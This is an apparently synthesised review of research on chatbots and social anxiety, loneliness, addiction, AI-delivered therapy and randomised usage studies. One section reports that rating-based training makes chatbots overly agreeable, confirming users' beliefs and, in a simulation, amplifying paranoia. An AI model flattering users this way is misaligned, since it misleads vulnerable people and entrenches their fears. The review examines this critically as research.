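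The analysis used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each score from the previous wave's scores. For example, it estimates whether students who felt better supported by chatbots became more anxious than students who were equally anxious at the start but felt less supported. The coefficients are standardised.

| Earlier score | Later score | First to second wave | Second to third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
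| Support from chatbots | Social interaction anxiety | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| Social interaction anxiety | Loneliness | 0.198 | 0.232 |
| Support from chatbots | Loneliness | −0.043 (not significant) | −0.166 |

Students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious than their earlier anxiety would predict, and more anxious students were later lonelier. The indirect effect of chatbot support on loneliness through anxiety was 0.038. Between the second and third waves, however, chatbot support also predicted less loneliness, and this association was about four times as large as the indirect effect. It appeared only among students with enough support from real people, with a coefficient of −0.287 for those with strong support and close to zero for those with weak support.

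The effect on anxiety is modest. Each additional standard deviation of chatbot support was associated with about 1.9 points more anxiety eight weeks later, on a scale from 0 to 80. Average anxiety fell from 41 to 34 over the same period, so anxiety may simply have fallen more slowly among students who felt supported by chatbots.

In the three waves, chatbot support predicted later anxiety, and anxiety predicted later loneliness. These results don't rule out that loneliness also predicts later anxiety, or that anxious students turn to chatbots for support. Jiangnan Hu's model included such reverse paths, but the article's main text doesn't give their coefficients. Li, Shi and colleagues cite other longitudinal research in which loneliness predicted later social anxiety, so each could well increase the other. Loneliness and chatbot use may have a similar relationship. A meta-analysis of 21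 papers, cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found positive associations in both directions.

A more serious problem is that lasting differences between people can look like effects over time. Suppose that some students are always more anxious and always feel more supported by chatbots, and that neither affects the other. Let anxiety in one wave correlate with anxiety in the next at 0.6, and let chatbot support correlate with anxiety at 0.3, whether in the same wave or the next. The cross-lagged coefficient for support would then be

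(0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.13

although support has no effect at all. This is close to the 0.16 that Jiangnan Hu found. A more elaborate model can separate lasting differences from changes within each person, but it did not produce a stable solution with these data.

There are also doubts about the depression data. Average scores were almost the same in the second and third waves (12.4 and 12.5) and equally spread out, yet the article reports that 55 per cent of students passed the cut-off in one wave and 73 per cent in the other. The model controls for depression, so an error there could affect the other results.

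### How a chatbot could reinforce avoidance

If chatbot support slows recovery from social anxiety, the most likely reason is avoidance. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that socially anxious people may come to prefer chatbots to people because a chatbot can't reject them and has no needs of its own. Turning to a chatbot brings immediate relief, but like other forms of avoidance, it could keep the fear going.

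Dohnány and colleagues think that agreeable chatbots make this worse. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like being agreed with, so the training favours replies that confirm what a user already believes. For example, a user might write that their colleagues stopped talking when they walked in, and so must dislike them. A friend might suggest another explanation, but an overly agreeable chatbot may sympathise and treat the dislike as fact. The user then writes the next message with more conviction, and the chatbot responds to that.

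Dohnány and colleagues tested whether such a loop could arise by simulating 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user whose level of paranoia varied, and another played the chatbot. Greater paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. The simulation shows how this model can behave with a suspicious user, but no people took part and paranoia differs from social anxiety, so it doesn't show whether anxious people would enter such a loop.

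A chatbot could keep someone anxious even if it never said anything unhelpful. Suppose that a new student expects 8 out of 10 strangers to think badly of them, when only 2 would, and that each conversation with a stranger closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After *n* conversations, the student expects this many out of 10 to think badly of them:

2 + 6 × 0.9ⁿ

After 20 conversations the figure is 2.7. A student who talks to a chatbot on 15 of those occasions, and to strangers on only 5, still expects 5.5. But if the chatbot only fills evenings the student would have spent alone, it doesn't change the number of conversations with strangers or the fear.

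The argument therefore depends on whether chatbots replace human contact, which randomised trials can test better than surveys. Jiangnan Hu didn't measure how much time students spent with other people and warns against reading the results as evidence of replacement. The argument also depends on what the chatbot says, since a warm chatbot can still encourage someone to go to a party.

### The dispute over addiction

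Some researchers think addiction is the right model for the most troubled users. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports that researchers found all six components of addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, in an analysis of 318 online posts. The posts show that some young people experience their chatbot use as an addiction, but not how common this is, because people who are happy with their chatbot have less reason to write about wanting to stop.

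According to a summary published by Harvard, De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they respond to the user, are always available and carry little risk of rejection. De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional form and does not regard attachment as harmful in itself.

Reviews of the research are more cautious. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 51 publications, 22 of which contained empirical evidence that could bear on causes. Yan rated 16 as weak evidence about the direction of effects and six as moderate, and none supported a firm causal conclusion. Surveys repeatedly linked problematic use or dependence to social anxiety and loneliness, but Yan argues that they don't show which came first. Yan reserves the term "dependence" for people who have lost control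 of their use or are harmed by it, so heavy use or fondness for a chatbot is not enough. The review is also limited, because one person selected and judged all the studies and did not keep full records of the search.

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically and found the same confusion over terms. They narrowed 1,664 search results to 37 studies, most of which surveyed people only once. More than half concerned university students. Four studies treated dependence and addiction as the same thing, and three used dependence and reliance interchangeably without defining either. When Dagnino and colleagues regrouped the studies by what their questionnaires measured, social anxiety was consistently associated with compulsive use. The association therefore seems fairly secure, though its explanation remains uncertain. Another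 2026 review, in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, concluded that the 12 studies it covered do not establish either true attachment to chatbots or a distinct addiction.

The evidence from teenagers' posts and the reviews' doubts are compatible. A few people may be unable to stop using a chatbot although it harms them, while most people with raised questionnaire scores can stop or aren't being harmed. Researchers can't distinguish the two groups using a total score that adds up answers such as "sometimes". They would need to know whether people had tried to cut down and how much the use had harmed their sleep, work or friendships, ideally from records or other people as well as from the users.

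The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a narrower test, which is whether people who can't adapt to losing one particular AI companion suffer lasting distress or disruption beyond what their general dependence on AI would predict. Someone who could easily switch to another chatbot would not fit this description, however often they used their current one. The author calls this a proposed distinction, "not an established syndrome".

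Labelling a socially anxious person's chatbot use an addiction could affect their treatment. A therapist who sees an addiction might start by limiting the use. If the person uses the chatbot mainly because they are afraid of people, a limit alone could leave them with no one to talk to. Treating the fear might also reduce the use. But if they have lost control of their chatbot use, it might continue even after they become comfortable with people.

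## Chatbots used to reduce social anxiety

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is the standard psychological treatment for social anxiety disorder. Patients examine their anxious thoughts about social situations and change how they behave in them. A central technique is exposure, in which patients repeatedly and deliberately enter situations they fear, starting with easier ones. A chatbot could help with exposure as a coach or a practice partner, but it could also give people another way to avoid those situations.

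### Avoidance, exposure and the place of a chatbot

Avoidance prevents the good experiences that might contradict the fear. It also brings relief, so someone who dreads a party and decides to stay at home is more likely to stay at home next time. Even people who go may learn little if they rely on safety behaviours, small precautions such as rehearsing every sentence or hiding behind a phone. If the evening goes well, they still believe they would have embarrassed themselves without the precautions.

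Exposure gives people a chance to find out that they were wrong. For example, a man who fears that colleagues will laugh at his questions might work through these steps:

1. He writes down a prediction, such as "half the room will laugh".
2. He starts with something easier and asks one colleague a question over lunch.
3. He asks a question in a meeting without preparing the wording, and watches the other people instead of monitoring his own voice.
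4. He compares what happened with the prediction, then repeats the exercise or moves on to something harder.

Fear usually fades with repetition, and each failed prediction weakens the belief behind it. Therapists call testing such a prediction a behavioural experiment. ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), a trial registry entry, describes a nine-week Swedish programme with one module on behavioural experiments and two on graded exposure. Other modules cover questioning anxious thoughts, turning attention outwards, social skills and preventing relapse.

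A conversation with a chatbot can affect this learning in two ways. It may teach some fraction *s* of what a conversation with a person would teach, and it may change the number of conversations the user has with people by *d*. Measured in conversations with people, its total effect is

*s* + *d*

The value of *s* is probably well below 1, because someone who thinks a chatbot can't reject them learns little from it about how often people do. Suppose *s* is 0.2. If rehearsing with a chatbot leads a woman to make a telephone call she would otherwise have avoided, *d* is 1 and the effect is 1.2. If she uses the chatbot when she would otherwise have talked to no one, *d* is 0 and the effect is 0.2. If it replaces a conversation with a person, *d* is −1 and the effect is −0.8. With these invented numbers, a chatbot that never led to extra conversations with people would do harm overall if more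 than one in five of its conversations replaced a conversation with a person.

### Four weeks with Luda Lee

In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 176 South Korean university students, half of them men. They encouraged the students to chat at least three times a week for four weeks with Luda Lee, a companion chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old female student. Luda is meant to be a friend, so the study examined regular company more than exposure to feared social situations.

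| Measure | Start | Two weeks | Four weeks | Total fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 27.97 | 26.78 | 26.39 | 0.14 |
| Social anxiety | 25.30 | 24.44 | 23.20 | 0.15 |

Both decreases were statistically significant but small. Social anxiety was measured with the Liebowitz scale, but the scores look too low for its usual range of 0 to 144. Even the Korean patients whom Kim and colleagues cite for comparison averaged only 30.6. The Korean version may count only the fear ratings or only the avoidance ratings, so the usual cut-offs may not apply.

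All the students used Luda, so the study cannot show how they would have changed without it. One likely influence is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be closer to average the next time. The students started at 25.3, compared with a reported average of 19.2 for Korean students. If they joined when they felt unusually anxious, and scores four weeks apart correlate at about 0.8, the expected fall without any chatbot would be

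(25.3 − 19.2) × (1 − 0.8) ≈ 1.2

which is more than half of the observed 2.1 points. The fall would be smaller if the students were always more anxious than average.

People can also improve while they wait for treatment. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI therapy programs in Sweden. Social anxiety among people on the waiting list fell by 0.54 standard deviations in four weeks, more than three times the fall in the Luda study.

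The students' other answers are inconclusive. Scores for both negative and positive feelings fell, possibly because students gave less extreme answers as they got used to the questionnaires. Depression and stress did not change significantly. Students who disclosed more to Luda were less lonely after four weeks than others who had started equally lonely, but disclosure did not predict their social anxiety.

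Kim and colleagues conclude that four weeks with a companion chatbot significantly reduced loneliness and social anxiety. That conclusion is too strong because the study had no control group. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend a randomised trial.

### AI and human feedback in internet therapy

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Stockholm University with 263 adults. Participants averaged 73 on the Liebowitz scale, well above the cut-off of 60 for the generalised form of the disorder. Those in treatment worked through a nine-week Swedish online programme that included exposure exercises.

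Four groups also received weekly written feedback on their homework. In two groups, an OpenAI model wrote the feedback and a psychologist checked it without changing any messages. In the other two groups, 13 therapists wrote it, ten of whom were psychology students in their final semester. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about the source and misled the rest. At the end, participants rated whether they thought AI or a human had written the feedback, from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

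| Feedback written by | Participants told | People | Average guess about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| No feedback (self-help) | – | 44 | – |
| Waiting list | – | 43 | – |

The treatment worked well. After nine weeks, people in the five treatment groups scored 13.6 points lower on the Social Phobia Inventory, which runs from 0 to 68, than those on the waiting list (95 per cent confidence interval 9.3 to 18.0).

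The difference between AI and human feedback was much smaller. Average scores fell from 39.9 to 28.2 with AI feedback and from 40.4 to 24.2 with human feedback. In the main analysis, which also used the earlier scores of people who dropped out, the AI groups finished an estimated 1.15 points worse, with a confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse.

The trial asked whether AI feedback was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a tolerable margin. Hlynsson and colleagues set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations:

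0.30 × 11.07 ≈ 3.32 points

The confidence interval extends beyond this, to 5.91, so the trial could not establish non-inferiority. It also could not show that AI feedback was worse. It had stopped early, with 263 of the planned 480 people, and only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback answered the final questionnaire. In an analysis of those 96, the AI groups did 3.12 points worse, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

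Stockholm University's news release *AI or human?* (2026) gives the therapist groups' final score as about 26 instead of 24.2, which makes the gap look about half as large. The 26 may be the average for all four feedback groups, which was 26.2.

Neither AI nor human feedback had a detectable benefit. The self-help group finished at 24.4, although only 20 of its 44 members answered. If feedback contributes little to this treatment, AI and human feedback would produce similar results even if one were much better than the other.

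Participants' beliefs about the source of the feedback also made no detectable difference to their symptoms. But the deception was only partly convincing, since people who were told that their AI feedback came from a human still tended to think it came from AI. The trial is therefore a weak test of the effect of firmly believing that a person is reading one's homework.

Of the trial's 263 participants, 49 per cent preferred human feedback, 13 per cent preferred AI feedback and 37 per cent had no preference. Human feedback also seemed more credible to 74 per cent of the people who answered questions about credibility before the trial. These are unusually direct data on what people with marked social anxiety prefer, and they don't support the claim that such people generally prefer a machine. The figures may understate the preference for humans, because the recruitment material mentioned AI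 and could have put off people who disliked the idea.

However, written feedback is a mild form of human contact, and AI might appeal more when it replaces a meeting. *Safety and efficacy of modular digital psychotherapy*, a report on an app that delivers CBT without a therapist, notes that fear of interacting with therapists can make people delay seeking treatment.

Carlbring, who has received fees from OpenAI, told Stockholm University, "We have not shown that AI can replace psychologists". The AI in this trial commented on a programme that sends people out to face the situations they fear, rather than acting as a substitute for company.

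### AI therapy without a human therapist

*Anna vs. Judith* tested AI in a larger role. It randomly assigned 102 people with high social anxiety to one of two smartphone programs or a waiting list for four weeks. One program delivered CBT, including exposure, and the other delivered psychodynamic therapy, which explores hidden feelings and recurring patterns in relationships. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

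| Advantage over the waiting list on the Social Phobia Inventory | After four weeks | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Psychodynamic program | 5.3 points (p = 0.204) | 7.9 points (p = 0.038) |
| CBT program | 2.2 points (p = 0.727) | 6.2 points (p = 0.111) |

The later results look more promising, but only 43 of the 68 people assigned to a program answered at that point, compared with 31 of the 34 on the waiting list. If people who had not improved were more likely to drop out, the results could overstate the programs' benefits. Encryption also prevented the researchers from seeing how much people used the programs, so they could not check whether the CBT users had done their exposure exercises.

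Users valued getting help immediately without feeling judged. One found it easier to be themselves with the chatbot than with a human, whose expectations they would try to meet. But heavy use can become a problem of its own. Another user was overwhelmed because the chatbot kept replying, and wanted built-in limits.

Two reviews that looked at anxiety in general, rather than social anxiety, disagree on whether chatbots reduce it. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found no significant effect on anxiety across eight studies. Only one of those studies used exposure, which the reviewers think may partly explain the result. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined 18 studies of adolescents and young adults and found a reduction of 0.37 standard deviations, but the results varied widely between studies.

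### Rehearsing with simulated characters

Zhang, Tsang and Peng (2024), in *VChatter*, built a system that uses chatbots for the exposure itself. One chatbot plays a therapist, and others play the people whom the user is afraid to talk to. All of them run on GPT-4 and speak through animated figures. The programme lasts six days, with two easy, two medium and two hard scenarios. A session runs as follows:

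1. The user and the therapist character plan the day's exercise. On the first day they also look for the source of the fear. A student who is afraid of talking to teachers, for example, might say whether the problem is the teacher's authority or being called to the office.
2. The therapist character proposes a setting, a person and a task, such as ordering food from a café server of the opposite sex. The user copies these into the system and can make them easier.
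3. The user carries out the task in conversation with the simulated person and can ask for help. An easy scenario takes about ten minutes and a hard one about thirty. One hard scenario is a game of truth or dare with two characters.
4. The user tells the therapist character how it went and receives advice for the next day.

Ten students tried the system. All had scored at least 60 on the Liebowitz scale, but none had a clinical diagnosis. Their average score on a social anxiety questionnaire for adolescents fell from 57.9 to 52.2, about half a standard deviation. On a seven-point scale, their avoidance of social activities fell from 5.7 to 4.4. They also reported less fear and isolation, though the figures for these two in the paper's text are swapped in its table.

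The study had ten participants and no control group, so it has the same weakness as the Luda study. Regression to the mean is a particular concern because only students with high scores could take part. They also rated their own avoidance after only six days, and nobody checked whether they had begun to socialise more.

Eight of the ten students preferred practising in the simulation to practising with real people. They could take their time over a reply, and one felt the virtual person would not form a bad impression of her. But these comforts remove much of what exposure is supposed to make people face. Another student said the characters in the hard scenarios were too gentle. Zhang and colleagues had made them friendly because people in an earlier survey wanted that. A practice partner sometimes has to be impatient or bored, even if a warm manner may suit a counselling chatbot.

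The therapist character advised one student to think of strangers as robots, which she found useful. This might get her through a conversation, but it could also work as a safety behaviour. If she can talk to strangers only by pretending they aren't people, she learns little about how people respond to her.

A different approach uses AI to prepare people for imaginal exposure, in which patients picture a feared situation in vivid detail. Many find it hard to create and sustain a suitable story by themselves. Wang and Hong (2026), in *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, describe a tool that writes these stories. Five therapists and 19 people with symptoms of social anxiety evaluated it. The scenarios stayed within a "window of tolerance", the range in which anxiety is strong enough to be useful but not overwhelming. Users and therapists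 wanted more continuity and better adaptation to the individual. The evaluation supports using the tool for preparation but does not establish that it reduces social anxiety.

### What socially anxious people want from a chatbot

In the 2025 survey of 159 adults by Wang and colleagues, 19 per cent said they would definitely use a chatbot for help with social anxiety, and another 63 per cent were open to it. The researchers counted 111 respondents as showing signs of social anxiety, although 94 scored as having at least mild symptoms on the questionnaire. Only nine of the 111 had already used a chatbot for help with social anxiety, and 59 had not sought any help.

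| Severity of social anxiety | People | Not interested | Open to it | Definitely willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 25% | 59% | 17% |
| Moderate | 25 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Severe | 14 | 7% | 57% | 36% |
| Very severe | 27 | 7% | 67% | 26% |

The 28 people with mild symptoms were not significantly more or less willing than those with none. With earlier chatbot use held constant, people with severe or very severe symptoms had roughly three times the odds of being more willing. However, these two groups were small, and only five people in one and seven in the other were "definitely willing".

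In the interviews, people with more severe symptoms mainly valued a chatbot that did not judge them and seemed to understand their feelings. Those with milder symptoms cared more about accuracy, reliability and staying in control of the conversation. People who distrusted the chatbot often mentioned its limited grasp of context. In the survey, people who trusted chatbots more were also more willing to use them (correlation 0.30), but they may trust a chatbot because they already like the idea of using one.

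The survey of 36 people that preceded VChatter seems to show the opposite effect of severity. Asked from 1 to 7 how helpful a conversational agent could be for social anxiety, people who scored 30 to 59 on the Liebowitz scale averaged 6.33. The 19 who scored 60 or more averaged only 4.74. But six of these 19 apparently gave the lowest possible rating and refused any kind of social interaction. The average for the other 13 would then be

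(19 × 4.74 − 6 × 1) / 13 ≈ 6.5

which is about the same as in the less anxious group. Most of the highly anxious people were therefore enthusiastic, while a minority wanted nothing to do with it.

The two surveys' results may also differ because their questions covered different kinds of help. Wang and colleagues asked about support, which can mean comfort and advice, while the other survey covered an agent that holds practice conversations, which may sound like another social demand. If so, some of the most anxious people would accept a chatbot that consoles them but refuse one that makes them practise, although practice is closer to the treatment that works.

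### Does practice carry over to people?

Some of what people practise with a chatbot should be useful with other people. One VChatter user learned to ask a server for recommendations before ordering and planned to do the same in real restaurants. Such practice could be enough for someone whose main fear is not knowing what to say. It is less likely to help someone who can already hold a conversation but expects others to despise them, because that belief is about people rather than chatbots.

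The simulation also leaves out parts of real conversation that can be frightening. Shen and colleagues point out that chatbot users control the pace, whereas a person at a party may walk away during a long silence. VChatter's scenes had at most two characters, which limited their use for a student who feared speaking in front of a class. Designers could add impatient characters, time limits and larger audiences, though this might drive away users who came because the chatbot felt safe.

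Evidence that the benefits of talking to a chatbot carry over to interactions with people is so far anecdotal. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a Korean psychiatrist described a patient who had rarely told anyone their inner thoughts. After using a chatbot, the patient spoke more openly in treatment and reported trying new ways of behaving with other people. Other psychiatrists in the study described patients who talked to a chatbot for most of the day or felt that it understood them better than their families did.

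Treatment developers can follow online work with practice among people, rather than rely on online gains carrying over to real life. *Internet-based self-help with therapist feedback and in vivo group exposure* (2006) tested this approach long before language models. Its 64 participants with social phobia either waited or followed a nine-week online programme with two in-person group exposure sessions. The treated group improved more on most measures, although the design doesn't show how much the in-person sessions contributed.

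A direct test of carry-over would randomly assign anxious people to rehearse with a chatbot, practise with people or do neither. Everyone would then say how badly they expected a stranger to judge them, and talk to that stranger. Comparing these expectations between the two practice groups would give an estimate of *s*, how much people learn from a chatbot conversation relative to one with a person. Participants would also keep a diary of their everyday conversations over the following weeks, to estimate *d* and show whether those who had rehearsed with a chatbot talked to others more or less.

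## Effects of chatbot use on contact with other people

Three randomised studies provide evidence on whether chatbots replace contact with other people. Researchers gave people a companion chatbot in one, changed how people talked to ChatGPT in another, and temporarily took AI assistants away in the third.

### Three weeks with Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Participants had to do their task for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and send in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 people who finished the study did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

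Participants filled in questionnaires at the start and end of each week. The one on social health measured how happy they were with their friendships, their family relationships and their place in the community. Compared with the word games, Replika had no significant effect on social health or loneliness. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how harmful or helpful the task had been for their social lives.

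With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at a single time point, the true difference would have to be about

2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45

standard deviations. For comparison, loneliness fell by only 0.14 standard deviations among the students who chatted with Luda Lee.

The groups did differ on one measure, in which participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now" from 1 to 5. After a week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks, but by day 21 there was no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be the opposite of replacement. But the statements don't specify whose company, so some participants may have wanted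 more of Replika's.

People who wanted company more on the first day later attributed more human qualities to Replika (correlation 0.40), while lonelier people did not (0.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a loneliness score does not capture the motivation to seek contact. In Sette and colleagues' study, both shy and avoidant students were lonely, but only the shy students had much desire to approach people.

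Those who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had more impact on their social lives (0.52). This score ignored direction, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" both counted as 3 and "neutral" as 0. Anthropomorphism statistically mediated the link between wanting company and impact, with an indirect effect of

0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

out of a total of 0.29. Guingrich and Graziano consider this a possible cause for concern. Yet when they took direction into account, people who anthropomorphised Replika more rated its impact as more *helpful*, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. Anthropomorphism had no significant relation to scores on the social health questionnaire, so the ratings of impact may mostly show how much people liked Replika.

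Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. Most people who try a companion chatbot because a researcher pays them evidently don't form a habit of using it, but people who seek one out themselves may be different.

Guingrich and Graziano measured the Big Five, sociability and social competence, but they did not use a social anxiety scale.

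### Four weeks of assigned conversations with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report the experiment that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly varied two things:

- how people talked with ChatGPT: by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice
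- what they talked about: personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked.

This made nine groups of about 109 people. None of the four outcomes (loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use) differed significantly between the assigned conditions. 404 Media quotes a finding from an earlier version of the paper that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", but the revised abstract no longer includes this. Preference for AI over people was not one of the four outcomes, so the shift in preferences described earlier for this experiment could still be real.

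Guingrich and Graziano report from the earlier version that, on average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether either change would have happened without it.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The associations were small, with coefficients no larger than about 0.06 in the earlier version. Emotional dependence and problematic use were also higher among people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it. The researchers did not randomise how long people talked beyond the daily minimum, so long conversations may have kept some participants from seeing friends, while others may have talked longer because their friends were away. Social anxiety was not one of the outcomes, and the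 abstract does not list it among the personal characteristics that mattered.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In the Stanford-led study *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 American ChatGPT users agreed to stop using AI assistants, 306 of them for 14 days and 319 for one day. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked participants' accounts for new messages.

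Productivity was the most frequent purpose of chatbot use for 84 per cent of participants, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
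| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of contact in person | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions per day | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising per day | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The fall in loneliness is small. If the two groups were equally lonely at the start, a random person from the 14-day group would end up less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53 times in 100.

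According to the abstract, giving up AI significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the average increase was not statistically significant. The claim is based on a trend in which the gap between the groups widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day (p < 0.001), or about 0.3 over the two weeks. People may need several days to rearrange their habits, which would make the trend more informative than the average. For the number of interactions, both the average and the trend were significant.

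In the 14-day group, 42 per cent of responses to a question about changes in social life described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. In 19 per cent, people said they had sought more interaction with others. In only 8 per cent did people explicitly mention turning to someone for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations.

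Among the 442 people who answered two weeks after the study ended, loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations lower in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The difference during the study was 0.10, but the effect had not necessarily grown. If the p-values are two-sided, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly −0.19 to −0.01 during the study and −0.30 to −0.03 afterwards, which overlap substantially. The 14-day group also said they were still using AI less, but ChatGPT records shared by 326 people did not show a significant difference in use between the groups, so it is unclear why the effect lasted.

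Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to improve their social lives. If they were simply giving hopeful answers, their emotional state and general well-being might also have improved, but neither did significantly. Uneven completion rates may also have biased the results, since 86 per cent of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, who stood to earn much less. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they adjusted for this. They admitted only people who would give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which probably excluded some of those most attached to it.

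The outcomes included loneliness, social support and several measures of contact, but not social anxiety.

### Why the three results are compatible

The studies appear to disagree about whether chatbots affect people's social lives, but each made a different comparison.

| | Replika study | ChatGPT conversation study | Deactivation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 183 | 981 | 625 |
| Length | 21 days | 28 days | 14 days |
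| Comparison | Companion chatbot or word games | Different ways of using ChatGPT | 14 days or one day without AI |
| Main use | Company | Set by the researchers | Practical tasks |
| Social anxiety scale | No | None reported | No |

A chatbot could affect loneliness in at least three ways. It takes time that people might have spent with others (*T*), answers questions they might have asked someone else (*H*), and provides some comfort (*C*). Its total effect on loneliness is then

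*T* + *H* − *C*

The following numbers, in standard deviations of loneliness, are invented.

| Invented data | *T* | *H* | *C* | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant for everyday tasks | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | +0.10 |
| Companion chatbot | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | +0.03 |
| Word games | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |

Giving up the assistant would lower loneliness by 0.10, the reduction Zhao and colleagues found. But a study comparing the companion chatbot with word games would find a difference of only 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, because both take the same time away from other people. Guingrich and Graziano's study was far too small to detect that difference. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, every group used ChatGPT, so comparing the nine conditions could not reveal effects common to all of them. The null result means only that voice and topic made no detectable difference.

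The type of use matters for the same reason. Ten minutes of small talk with Replika probably doesn't stop anyone from asking a colleague for help, but an assistant that answers work questions can. Zhao and colleagues found signs of replacement among people who mostly weren't looking for company from AI, so their result provides little evidence about what would happen if users of companion chatbots gave them up. Those users might meet more people, or they might just lose the comfort the chatbots gave them.

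The number of minutes people spent with AI is a less convincing explanation. The minimum was 210 minutes in the Replika study and 140 in the ChatGPT conversation study. In the deactivation study, people who normally used AI for 15 minutes a day gave it up for 13 more days than the comparison group, a total of 195 minutes, though many participants must have been heavier users. The amount of daily use also did not change the effect of giving up AI on loneliness (0.002, p = 0.965). Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (−0.109, p = 0.021). The habit of asking AI instead of people may take months to form, in which case a study of a few weeks with a new chatbot would detect little of its effect. But early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

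### A chatbot or a random student

beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues that, unlike the other three, compared a chatbot with a human partner. For two weeks, 296 students in their first semester at university texted a random fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam or wrote a short journal entry each day. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen actively, validate feelings and express care.

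Students who texted a person became less lonely and felt less isolated than those who kept a journal, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. Students who texted a chatbot exchanged a similar number of messages, about eight to ten a day, so message volume can't explain the human partner's advantage. A student partner may have offered things the chatbot could not, such as the prospect of meeting on campus.

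This comparison shows that spending an evening with a chatbot instead of texting a stranger could leave someone lonelier, even if it is no worse than an evening with a journal. It is uncertain whether that applies to socially anxious students, because the reported outcomes were loneliness, isolation and mood. The anxious students in Brown and colleagues' study were uncomfortable with the kind of partner a random stranger would be.

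### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

In the Character.AI survey by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 1,131 users rated their life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and sense of belonging. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (−0.48, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The result was similar when the researchers identified companionship use from users' descriptions of their chatbots (−0.32) or from the chat histories of 237 people (−0.27). However, more intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being in the full sample (0.27).

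The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but a standardised well-being score would average zero and the intercept is 4.57, so well-being was on its original scale. Using a chatbot mainly for companionship was therefore associated with a well-being score about half a point lower.

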